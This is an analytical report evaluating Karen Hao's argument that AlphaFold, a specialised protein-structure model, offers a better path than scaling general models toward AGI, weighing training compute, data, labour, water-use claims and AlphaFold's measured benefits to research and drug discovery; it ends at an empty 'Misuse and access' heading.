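# Karen Hao's case for AlphaFold as an alternative to scaling toward AGI

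## What Hao argues and what AlphaFold is meant to show

Karen Hao is a journalist who covers the artificial intelligence industry. She studied mechanical engineering at MIT and has worked as senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and as a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, according to the Whiting Foundation's profile *Karen Hao*. Her book *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, is a history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In it, Hao also argues that the largest AI companies behave like colonial empires, taking data, labour, land and water from people who get little back. She criticises what she calls the "scale-at-all-costs" approach of seeking progress in AI mainly by using more training data and computing power. She often gives AlphaFold as an example of what she would rather see. AlphaFold is a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins.

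OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, but OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company pursues AGI with general-purpose models, which learn from broad data, such as text from across the internet, and can be used for many tasks. AlphaFold is a task-specific model, trained for one defined problem.

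That problem concerns how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding the shape used to take slow and expensive laboratory experiments (Fortune, 2025). Calculating it was close to hopeless, because a typical chain has far too many possible configurations for a computer to search one by one (*Introductory Notes*, *Daedalus*, 2026). AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, avoids that search. It learned from proteins whose shapes were already known, and it uses what it learned to predict the shape of a new sequence. It is a Transformer, the same kind of neural network that chatbots use, but DeepMind trained it on protein data instead of ordinary text. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

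### Where Hao makes the argument

Hao gave the fullest version of her argument in June 2025, in Democracy Now!'s extended interview *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World*. After she said she wanted more small, task-specific models, the host, Amy Goodman, asked how they could be used for drug discovery, and Hao gave AlphaFold as an example. She said that DeepMind had trained it only on amino acid sequences and protein structures, not on the entire internet, and that it helps enormously in understanding disease and finding drugs. The same year, in Scientific American's interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she described it as a specialised tool trained on a "relatively modest number of computer chips".

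She went further in a keynote at MIT in March 2026. According to MIT SHASS's report *What's the right path for AI?*, she told the audience that with AlphaFold "there's no need for fast supercomputing", since the datasets and the model are both small. The modest number of chips she described in the magazine is presumably modest compared with the hundreds of thousands that she says now train a single chatbot model. A tool that needs no fast supercomputing uses little computing by any standard, so AlphaFold could support the magazine's claim without supporting this one.

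Hao's remarks are best known for a comparison she made in *AI Whistleblower*, an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. She said "AI" is a word like "transportation", which covers everything from a bicycle to a rocket. She compared AlphaFold to a bicycle and the big general models to rockets, which nobody would take from Dallas to Austin.

All of these are spoken remarks. Hao's book ends with a different example, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, so the AlphaFold argument is best attributed to her interviews and talks.

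### The argument, premise by premise

Hao does not set the argument out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Scaling is a choice, not a necessity.
2. Small, curated datasets can yield powerful models.
3. Such models need little computing power, and so do less harm.
4. AlphaFold delivered a large benefit in this way.
5. Talent and money should therefore move to such systems.

Hao draws her first premise from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose book *Power and Progress* surveys a thousand years of technology. She explains in Griffith Review's *Age of the tech empires* (2026) that a technology comes into being when an idea attracts a rallying ambition, capital and political will. Plenty of other ideas never find backers, so the success of those that do was not inevitable. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) make a related complaint about their own field in *Hype,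 Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They describe research programmes driven by a race for bigger models, bigger datasets and more computing power, though they grant that scale has improved benchmark results on many tasks. In *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, a blogger who admires much of Hao's reporting is less persuaded by the history, arguing that a technology can depend on people's beliefs and still be impossible to prevent, because an idea that one society declines to fund will turn up in another.

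That objection applies to whether anyone could stop the scaling, but leaves open whether anyone needs to scale. On the question of need, Hao makes two claims that require different evidence. The first is that society can get large benefits from AI without giant models. The second, which she also makes on The Diary Of A CEO, is that more efficient methods could produce "the very same capabilities" as giant models. AlphaFold is relevant only to the first claim. It does not write, translate or program, so it cannot show that a cheaper system could do those things. For that, Hao relies on other cases, chiefly the Chinese chatbot model DeepSeek. The bicycle comparison obscures the difference between the two claims, because a bicycle can replace a rocket only on trips that a bicycle can make.

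The second premise is easier to defend, since it requires only that small datasets *can* be enough. Hao's other usual example is medical imaging. Developers train a network on scans of one type of breast cancer to recognise its earliest signs, which helps a radiologist find the disease sooner. Both examples depend on people having "curated" the data for the problem and chosen a problem that suits the method. Hao acknowledged this at MIT, where she called AlphaFold a small model for a "well-scoped problem that lends itself to the computational strengths of AI". The qualification is sensible, but it narrows the premise, because many things people want from AI are not well scoped.

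Her third premise combines two kinds of harm. The first comes from computing power. Less data requires less computation, and so less energy, lower emissions and fewer data centres drawing on local water and power. Her example in the Democracy Now! interview is the supercomputer that Elon Musk built in Memphis, where some 35 methane gas turbines pollute a community that already lacked clean air. Her figures need checking case by case, since she acknowledged in November 2025 that a unit conversion error had led the book to overstate the water use of one data centre in Chile a thousandfold. The second kind of harm comes from the data itself. Companies that scrape the whole English-language internet also collect its worst content, she told Griffith Review, and then hire poorly paid workers to read and label that content so that a filter can learn to block it. Hao met such workers in Kenya, and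 the work had left some of them traumatised. A collection of protein structures contains no such content. This second point seems to be the stronger half of the premise, because it would hold even if AlphaFold turned out to have used a lot of computing power.

The fourth premise is a matter of record, and the report covers the evidence on computing power and on benefit separately below. The fifth is a recommendation. Hao told Scientific American that systems like AlphaFold are where "we should be putting our energy, time and talent". Her recommendation rests on the claim that general-purpose AI crowds out other work. She says too little money goes into medical imaging because the ChatGPTs of the world have captured the public's imagination.

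Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth. AlphaFold's success shows that the money was well spent once. Whether the next billion would produce another AlphaFold depends on how many problems remain with a clear target, good data and a large benefit if solved. For candidates, Hao often cites Climate Change AI, a non-profit that has documented uses of specialised models such as fitting renewable energy into the grid, cutting the energy demand of buildings and forecasting extreme weather. These uses are real, but a list of them is weak evidence that each could bring gains on the scale of AlphaFold's.

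### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The most modest conclusion one might draw from AlphaFold is that useful AI need not be large. This is a claim about resources, so whether it holds depends on what DeepMind spent.

A different conclusion is that useful AI need not be general. AlphaFold directly supports this, and would even if training it had taken a warehouse of chips, because a narrow model can still be enormous. Conversely, Hao describes DeepSeek as a general-purpose model whose makers used about a hundredth of the usual computing resources. Size and generality often go together in the current industry, which is probably why people tend to treat the two claims as one.

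No example of a useful specialised tool can establish that nobody should pursue AGI. A reader may be delighted with AlphaFold and still want AGI, or may even see AlphaFold as a step towards it. To argue from AlphaFold against AGI, Hao also needs the premises that the pursuit does serious harm now, that its promised benefits are speculative, and that it concentrates power in a few companies. She argues for all three, at much greater length than she discusses protein folding. She also told Scientific American that she does not think it worthwhile to build "agentic systems that take agency away from people". But she says she is criticising one approach, not all AI development, and that her goal is for the companies to stop acting as empires, not for the technology to disappear.

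### Why Hao thinks AGI is not a scientific goal

Part of AlphaFold's appeal, in Hao's view, is that its makers knew what they were trying to do. Anyone can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory. Hao complains that AGI has no similar test.

Hao traces the problem to the field's name. In 1956 a group of scientists met at Dartmouth to found a new discipline, and John McCarthy, a young professor there, called it "artificial intelligence", having earlier tried "automata studies". Some colleagues disliked the new name because it tied the field to recreating human intelligence, and scientists did not agree on what human intelligence is. Hao says there is still no agreement in psychology, biology or neurology. She argues that researchers therefore have no good measure of how close they are to AGI and no way of knowing when they have reached it.

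A company can use that vagueness. Hao listed four meanings that AGI has had in OpenAI's dealings on The Diary Of A CEO. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes it to Congress as a system that will cure cancer and solve climate change. Consumers hear about a wonderful digital assistant. In the agreement with Microsoft, it was a system that would generate $100 billion of revenue, and OpenAI's website uses the definition about economically valuable work. According to a passage of the book quoted in *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts*, Altman called AGI "a ridiculous and meaningless term" two days before OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

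Hao also calls the pursuit "quasi-religious". She reports that many who believe AGI is coming reason that if the brain is a statistical engine, a big enough statistical engine will match it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, held this view and once showed a conference a chart in which species with larger brains were more intelligent. Hao replies that this is a hypothesis science has not proved. In 2025 she cited a survey in which roughly 75 per cent of long-standing researchers outside industry did not think the field was on a path to AGI.

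Hao seems to move too quickly from the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to the claim that progress can't be measured. The blogger points out that the field tests systems on specific tasks, and that a machine able to do all of them about as well as a person would count as AGI whatever intelligence really is. OpenAI's published definition works in roughly this way. The terms "most" and "highly autonomous" are vague, but the definition refers to work that people are paid for, which economists can count. Hao herself treats it as meaningful when she infers from it that OpenAI wants to automate jobs away. It is also unfair to call an unproved hypothesis a faith, since research usually starts from one.

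The point about shifting definitions is harder to answer. The blogger replies that open-ended research never has a fixed end point. That is true, and it would be an adequate defence for a university department, but OpenAI was asking for more than a department would. In January 2025 Altman stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for private investment in computing infrastructure, and said that it would allow AGI "to get built here". Investors and the public may reasonably want to know what the money is meant to produce, which is difficult to check when the goal changes with the audience.

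### Te Hiku Media, the book's own alternative

*Empire of AI* closes with a much smaller example than AlphaFold. Te Hiku Media, run by Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, is a non-profit radio station in the far north of New Zealand that broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Colonial rule had nearly destroyed the language. About 90 per cent of Māori schoolchildren spoke it in 1913, but by 1985 only 12 per cent of Māori did, according to Hickey (2022). The station had decades of recordings, including some of elders, and wanted learners to be able to follow them with a transcript and click on words for a translation. Few people speak the language well enough to transcribe the recordings, and those who do have little time, so the station turned to speech recognition.

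The station first asked its community whether anyone wanted the tool. Once people agreed, it explained what it would use their recordings for and how it would protect them, and only then asked people to donate speech. Hao reported in MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) that within ten days some 2,500 people had made about 200,000 recordings, which came to 310 hours of speech paired with text, and that the first model reached 86 per cent accuracy. A later model transcribes with 92 per cent accuracy, according to Lee in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the blog of Nvidia, the chipmaker whose software the station used.

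Hao concludes that a couple of hundred hours of recordings can be enough, where developers of English speech models typically use thousands. In her article, though not in the interviews, she adds that Te Hiku used its recordings to adapt an existing open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. The small dataset was sufficient partly because Te Hiku did not have to build a model from nothing.

ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, now answers questions fluently in te reo, in the standardised form that schools teach, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). That is a different task from transcribing old recordings of elders, but it weakens any suggestion that only a small, local model could serve a small language at all.

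Hao's case for Te Hiku rests on more than accuracy. In an interview with the AI Now Institute in early 2026, she said she wants smaller, more specialised models, built with more participation from the people who will use them or live with their effects. Te Hiku meets all three criteria. It decided with its community whether to build the tool, and it refused to give the data to large technology companies, whatever else changed in the project. Mahelona and Jones call data "the last frontier of colonization" because, they argue, companies that once would have taken land now take data and sell it back as a service.

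AlphaFold has nothing like this, since a laboratory owned by one of the world's largest companies chose the problem, designed the system and decided how to release it. Consent matters less for proteins than for the voices of someone's grandparents, and few biologists would say that DeepMind wronged them by predicting structures. But if the complaint against the AI empires is that a few firms decide what to build and on what terms, it applies to AlphaFold too. A specialised model can spare a community the data centre and the scraping of its text without giving that community any say in how the model is built or used.

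## What AlphaFold and OpenAI's models needed: computing power, data and labour

Hao's second and third premises are that small, curated datasets can be enough and that models trained on them need little computing power. DeepMind published enough figures on AlphaFold 2 to check both claims. OpenAI discloses much less about its recent models, so the comparison relies on outside estimates for them.

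### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes, even where their amino acids differ. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it. Positions that tend to change together are therefore probably close in the folded protein.

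*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system handles a new protein sequence. It searches large databases for related sequences and lines them up in rows, so that each column holds the corresponding amino acid from every protein. It also searches the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures determined by experiment, for similar proteins and, if it finds any, uses a few as templates.

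The network then works on two tables. One holds the lined-up sequences, and the other holds estimates of where each amino acid in the new protein lies relative to every other. The network's 48 blocks pass information back and forth between the tables. The network updates the pairwise estimates using three amino acids at a time, because the distances among three points constrain one another. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

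The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a separate piece with its own position and orientation, starts all the pieces at the same point and moves them into place. The system feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it, and gives each part of the structure a confidence score.

To train the network, DeepMind gave it stretches of 256 amino acids from proteins in the PDB, compared the predicted positions with the measured ones and adjusted the network to reduce the error. DeepMind also hid some of the amino acids in the lined-up sequences and trained the network to fill them in, much as developers train some language models on text with missing words. Jumper and colleagues say that building geometry and physics into the network let it learn far more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB. This supports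 Hao's view that careful design can partly replace scale.

### How much computing power the training took

DeepMind trained the model on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a chip that Google designs for AI. The main run took about a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took about four more days.

Later accounts of the hardware disagree. VentureBeat reported 128 TPU chips, while Jumper said in Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025) that it was 128 GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI companies use. DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives about 16 TPUs, or 128 cores. That agrees with the paper, because Google Cloud's *TPU v3* documentation shows that Google counts eight cores as a single TPU when it rents them out. The documentation also shows that each chip has two cores, so DeepMind used 64 chips.

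Each chip can do at most 123 trillion operations a second, and eleven days is 950,400 seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation has to assume how much of their peak speed they reached. At 40 per cent, a plausible figure for a well-run job, the total in floating-point operations (FLOP) is:

64 chips × 123 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

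Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, uses the same method when a developer reports no total. It prefers to count a model's operations directly where it can, because the hardware method relies on an assumption about utilisation and is less accurate. Still, the estimate can't be far off, because even at full speed the chips could have done only 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in eleven days. DeepMind's announcement mentions "a few weeks" of training, which might double the estimate. The team trained one preliminary model and five final ones, so if all six took eleven days, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

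Eleven days on 64 chips is about 17,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, the high end of Epoch AI's price range for a much faster modern chip, that would cost about $50,000. At their average power draw, the chips would use less than 4 megawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is roughly a third of what an American home uses in a year.

Hao's remark in Scientific American about a "relatively modest number of computer chips" is therefore right, and close to DeepMind's description, but her later statement that AlphaFold doesn't need fast supercomputing is an exaggeration. She told Democracy Now! that the richest academic labs used to train models on perhaps a dozen chips, and Google on a couple of hundred. DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's hardware at roughly the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs, which by Hao's figures is closer to Google's scale than to an academic lab's.

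### How OpenAI's models compare

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlphaFold 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 | Published hardware and time, assumed utilisation |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | about 100 | OpenAI's own figure |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 7,000 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | about 40,000 to 190,000 | Outside estimate of chips and days, assumed utilisation |

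Training GPT-3 could have taken anywhere from about 40 to 200 times as much compute as training AlphaFold, depending on how heavily AlphaFold's chips were used. The figure for GPT-4 is less certain because OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, but Epoch AI counts it among the models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at that minimum, and assuming AlphaFold's chips ran at full speed, GPT-4 took over a thousand times as much compute as AlphaFold.

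The range for GPT-4.5 comes from applying the same formula to hardware estimates by Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The range is wide because the low end combines all the low estimates and the high end all the high ones.

OpenAI has released newer models, but outsiders know less about them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that training GPT-5 very likely took less computing power than training GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had found that it could get the same performance from a much smaller model by extending the later stage of training, which teaches a model to reason. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more computing power than GPT-4.5.

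AlphaFold 2 took about three times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, OpenAI's leading language model of 2019, so it was not especially small for its time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and its figures imply about 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2. The gap is so large now because language models have kept growing. At the monthly rate calculated in Epoch AI's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre could train an AlphaFold 2 about every 20 seconds.

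### What the final training run leaves out

Developers also need computing power to test many designs before the final training run and to serve users afterward. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. GPT-4.5's final run accounts for between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, on the same estimates of chips, days and prices. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

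The figure of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP covers training AlphaFold 2 but not developing it. DeepMind worked on AlphaFold for four years, and the version it entered in the 2018 round of CASP, a recurring blind test of structure prediction, was a completely different model from AlphaFold 2. The 2021 paper has 34 authors. DeepMind has not published how much computing it used on designs it discarded.

AlphaFold takes about a minute on one GPU to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, plus the time to search the databases. At that rate, predicting structures for all 180 million sequences that biologists had catalogued by late 2020 would take about 3 million GPU-hours, well over a hundred times the chip-hours of the training run. But DeepMind only has to predict each structure once, and anyone can look it up afterwards, whereas a chatbot has to compute nearly every answer afresh.

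### What AlphaFold learned from

Hao is right that DeepMind trained AlphaFold on amino acid sequences and protein structures, not on the internet. She calls the dataset small, but that is true only of the structures, of which DeepMind used about 170,000. It also used much larger databases of sequences with no known structure. The largest, which the team built and released, covers 2.2 billion sequences. Some come from samples of soil and seawater, in which researchers sequence whatever genetic material they find. This way of collecting data is closer to scraping than to curation, although the team did group similar sequences and discard the smallest groups.

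The network uses the databases to look up relatives of the protein in question, rather than analysing all 2.2 billion sequences one by one. Accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 relatives. Jumper and colleagues repeated their CASP predictions without some of the databases to test how much they matter. Removing either of the two main collections of environmental sequences lowered average accuracy by less than one point on a 100-point scale, while removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few.

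AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions. The team trained a model in the ordinary way and used it to predict the structures of 355,993 sequences that had no known structure. It kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from them and a quarter from the PDB. The team gave the new network less information about each protein than the old one had used, so that it would not simply reproduce the old one's predictions.

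Jumper and colleagues report that the network could reach high accuracy when trained on PDB structures alone, and that the extra step improved accuracy considerably. So Hao's second premise holds for the structures the network learned to match. But AlphaFold still needed bulk data, because even the version trained only on PDB structures looked up related sequences in the large databases.

### The cost of the Protein Data Bank

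The 170,000 structures were few but expensive to produce. Jumper told Science Friday that determining one takes a PhD student a year or more and costs maybe $100,000, and that scientists have deposited about 200,000 in the PDB over more than 50 years. At that price, replacing them all would cost about $20 billion, much of it for work in publicly funded laboratories.

This figure is rough because both of Jumper's numbers are round and the archive contains many near-duplicates. Counting only the 100,000 or so unique proteins that the 2021 paper mentions would halve the total to $10 billion, which is still about twice what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024.

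Biologists wanted these protein structures for their own research and would have paid for them even if DeepMind had never existed, so the money spent on them is not a cost of AlphaFold in the way that chips are a cost of OpenAI's models. The cost matters more for Hao's hope of repeating AlphaFold's success elsewhere. In a field with no such archive, somebody would have to pay for one first, or choose a problem where good data is cheap, as Te Hiku did with its volunteers' recordings.

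The energy comparison is similarly complicated. Jumper pointed out that scientists determine protein structures at synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that consume enormous amounts of power, and that AlphaFold uses far less electricity for an equivalent result. AlphaFold therefore saves energy on each new structure, but it could learn to make predictions only because experimenters had already used that power to determine other structures.

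### Scraped text and the people who label it

OpenAI's models learn from much less orderly data. Besides scraped web pages, companies use books and scientific articles, Hao says in Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI*. Most of the people who wrote that text never agreed to this use, whereas scientists deposited structures in the PDB so that others could use them.

OpenAI hired Kenyan workers through contractors to help build its filter. The workers read scraped text as well as abusive passages written by OpenAI's own models, which the company had prompted for more varied examples. They sorted each passage into detailed categories, such as whether it was violent and how graphic the violence was. Hao says they earned a few dollars an hour, if they were paid at all, while researchers on the same models received pay packages worth millions.

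Other workers rate a chatbot's answers so that it learns which ones people prefer. Hao told Scientific American about Winnie, who did this work for Remotasks, a platform owned by the contractor Scale AI. Winnie never knew which company the work was for or when it would arrive. She once waited months for a task, and when tasks came she would work 22 hours in a day to earn enough to feed her children.

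AlphaFold had no abusive text for workers to filter, and it didn't need human raters as chatbots do, because laboratory measurements supplied the right answers. Those measurements also took a great deal of labour, but the scientists who made them chose their projects and published the results under their own names.

Hao attributes these harms to scale, which is partly right for the filter. The need for rating work seems to depend more on the chatbot's purpose. A chatbot trained on far less text would still have to learn which answers people find helpful, and its developers would probably still pay people to judge its answers. Better pay and conditions for those workers would address the harm more directly than a smaller model would.

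### The error about water in Chile

Hao had to correct a figure for the water use of a data centre that Google had proposed for Cerrillos, a community of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. *Empire of AI* said that the site could use more than a thousand times as much water as the community's population. Hao repeated the claim to Democracy Now! in June 2025. She corrected it after Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., questioned it, as WIRED (2025) reported.

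Hao (2025) explains that the data centre's water figure was correct, but the residents' was a thousand times too small because a Chilean government document gave it in litres instead of cubic metres. Google had said the site could use 169 litres a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. The residents used about 5.1 billion litres in 2019. The true ratio of the data centre's potential use to the residents' use is 1.045, and the sentence was corrected to say that the data centre could use more water than the entire population.

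Masley considers even that too high, and in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the data centre's use at about 0.22 times the city's, and at 3 per cent of the municipal system that supplies it. Hao's number is the most that Google would be allowed to draw. She kept it because there is no strong scientific consensus on how far to discount it, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did at three sites in Spain. Her wording, that the centre "could use" this much, is accurate for a permit, but the site would probably use less.

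Hao also changed a passage in the book that said AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The word should have been "use", because data centres and power stations return some of the water they withdraw.

After the correction, the data centre might have used as much water as the city, rather than far more. That is still a lot for a single building, and residents had good reason to ask what they would get in return. But even before the correction, the case was weak evidence of the resources needed to pursue AGI. Google chose the site in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and data centres do many kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025.

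## How beneficial AlphaFold has been, and how that compares with general-purpose AI

Hao's fourth premise is that AlphaFold delivered a large benefit. That could mean that its predictions are accurate, that they help researchers, or that they make people healthier. The evidence is very strong that they are accurate and good that they help researchers, but there is little evidence yet that they make people healthier.

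### How accurate the predictions are

The organisers of CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and competing teams try to predict them. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a team places within a set distance of their measured positions, averaged over four cut-offs from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

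Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the winning team's average score rarely passed 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The test was blind and DeepMind did not run it, so these results are about as strong as evidence of an AI system's accuracy can be.

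But there is a lot of variation around the average. About 36 per cent of AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with 73 per cent for the bacterium E. coli, according to Kahn (2025), in *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app*. Some of the shortfall arises because some proteins have "disordered" regions whose shape depends on what is around them, which laboratory methods also struggle to determine. Even high-confidence predictions can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed very confidently were in the wrong position.

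AlphaFold 2 also typically predicts one default shape for each protein, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. But he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that a "whole string" of related problems remains. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape and how other molecules will bind to them. Binding is especially important in medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a protein.

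### What it has done for research

DeepMind put its first 365,000 predictions in a free public database in July 2021. A year later the database held more than 200 million, roughly a thousand times the number of structures in the PDB, and covered almost every protein that biologists had catalogued. Kahn reports that more than 3.3 million people have used AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory study how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. The laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led the team to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments supported the hypothesis.

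To measure AlphaFold's overall effect on research, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures had been measured before AlphaFold with proteins whose structures had not. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in a curated database of important ones had a measured structure, and for those a prediction added little. For the rest, it was usually the first detailed picture available. Hill and Stein counted the papers about each of 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that only reported a structure. After July 2021, research on the proteins without a previously measured structure rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the others. By 2024 the difference was more than 35 per cent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study.

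This method assumes that without AlphaFold, research on the two groups of proteins would have grown at the same rate. That is a large assumption, because the solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. But by 2024, papers about the unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers about the solved ones, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the change.

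The increase is relative, so it would look the same if biologists wrote no more papers than before but moved to less familiar proteins. Hill and Stein describe it as a shift in the direction of research. That shift is valuable because biologists had neglected most proteins, but it doesn't mean research has sped up.

More surprisingly, laboratories went on measuring structures at about the same rate as before, and many now use AlphaFold to do it. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the pattern to the structure. This is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no measured relative, the share that researchers solved from such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. AlphaFold has therefore made some experiments easier but has not reduced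 their number, so it has probably not yet saved the electricity that Jumper hoped it would save at synchrotrons.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report a more flattering figure in *AI in Science*. They found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than other structural biologists, and publish 2.5 per cent more papers. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the first result as an increase that researchers "see" when they use AlphaFold. If AlphaFold had caused an increase of that size among so many users, the total number of new structures should have risen noticeably, but it hardly changed. It is more likely that busy, well-funded laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers but say they can't establish cause. Their institute, the Innovation Growth Lab, calls the study independent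 and acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for it.

### From a protein structure to a medicine

Hao told Democracy Now! that AlphaFold helps enormously in finding drugs. Knowing a protein's structure helps mostly early in that process. Researchers first establish that a protein matters in a disease, then look for a molecule that binds to it. They then test promising molecules in animals and finally in people.

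Hill and Stein looked at whether AlphaFold had affected the search for molecules that bind to proteins, using a public database of binding experiments. They found no increase in experiments on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. The data are noisy, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so Hill and Stein could have missed an effect. They suggest that biologists need to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone will try to make drugs for them.

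Some individual cases are promising. Kahn reports that scientists used AlphaFold to identify two approved drugs that might also treat Chagas disease, a parasitic illness that kills more than 10,000 people a year. The most direct attempt to develop medicines with AlphaFold is Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021 and is also led by Hassabis. It uses AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, along with newer systems of its own. The company says its latest system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of binding.

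Isomorphic's drugs have taken longer than Hassabis predicted. He had said the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). He later said the original date was a slip of the tongue and that he had meant pre-clinical work (Quartz, 2026). When Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, it cited positive pre-clinical results but said its first programmes were still moving towards clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

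Other companies' AI drugs are further along, though none had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) explains. Its discoverers combined physics-based simulation with machine learning, so its approval would be little evidence for AlphaFold. AI drugs have tended to do better than others in the first phase of trials, but that advantage may not last, writes Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

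The tracker's figures imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter the first phase of trials get through the third. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan argues that the real obstacle for drug companies is the cost of testing molecules in people, and that they rarely lack ideas for molecules to test. Mahajan works for a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug, and so has an interest in this view, but the failure rates support it. If testing is the main obstacle, a better supply of candidate drugs helps less.

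None of this means that AlphaFold has failed as a medical tool. Getting from a protein's structure to a drug that patients can take usually takes 10 to 15 years, and AlphaFold's predictions have been public for little more than five. Saquinavir, a drug designed to fit a key HIV protein, reached patients in 1995, six years after scientists first published the protein's structure, but that was exceptionally quick because regulators sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Hao is right that AlphaFold helps scientists understand proteins, but it is too early to say that it helps enormously in finding drugs.

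### Misuse and access

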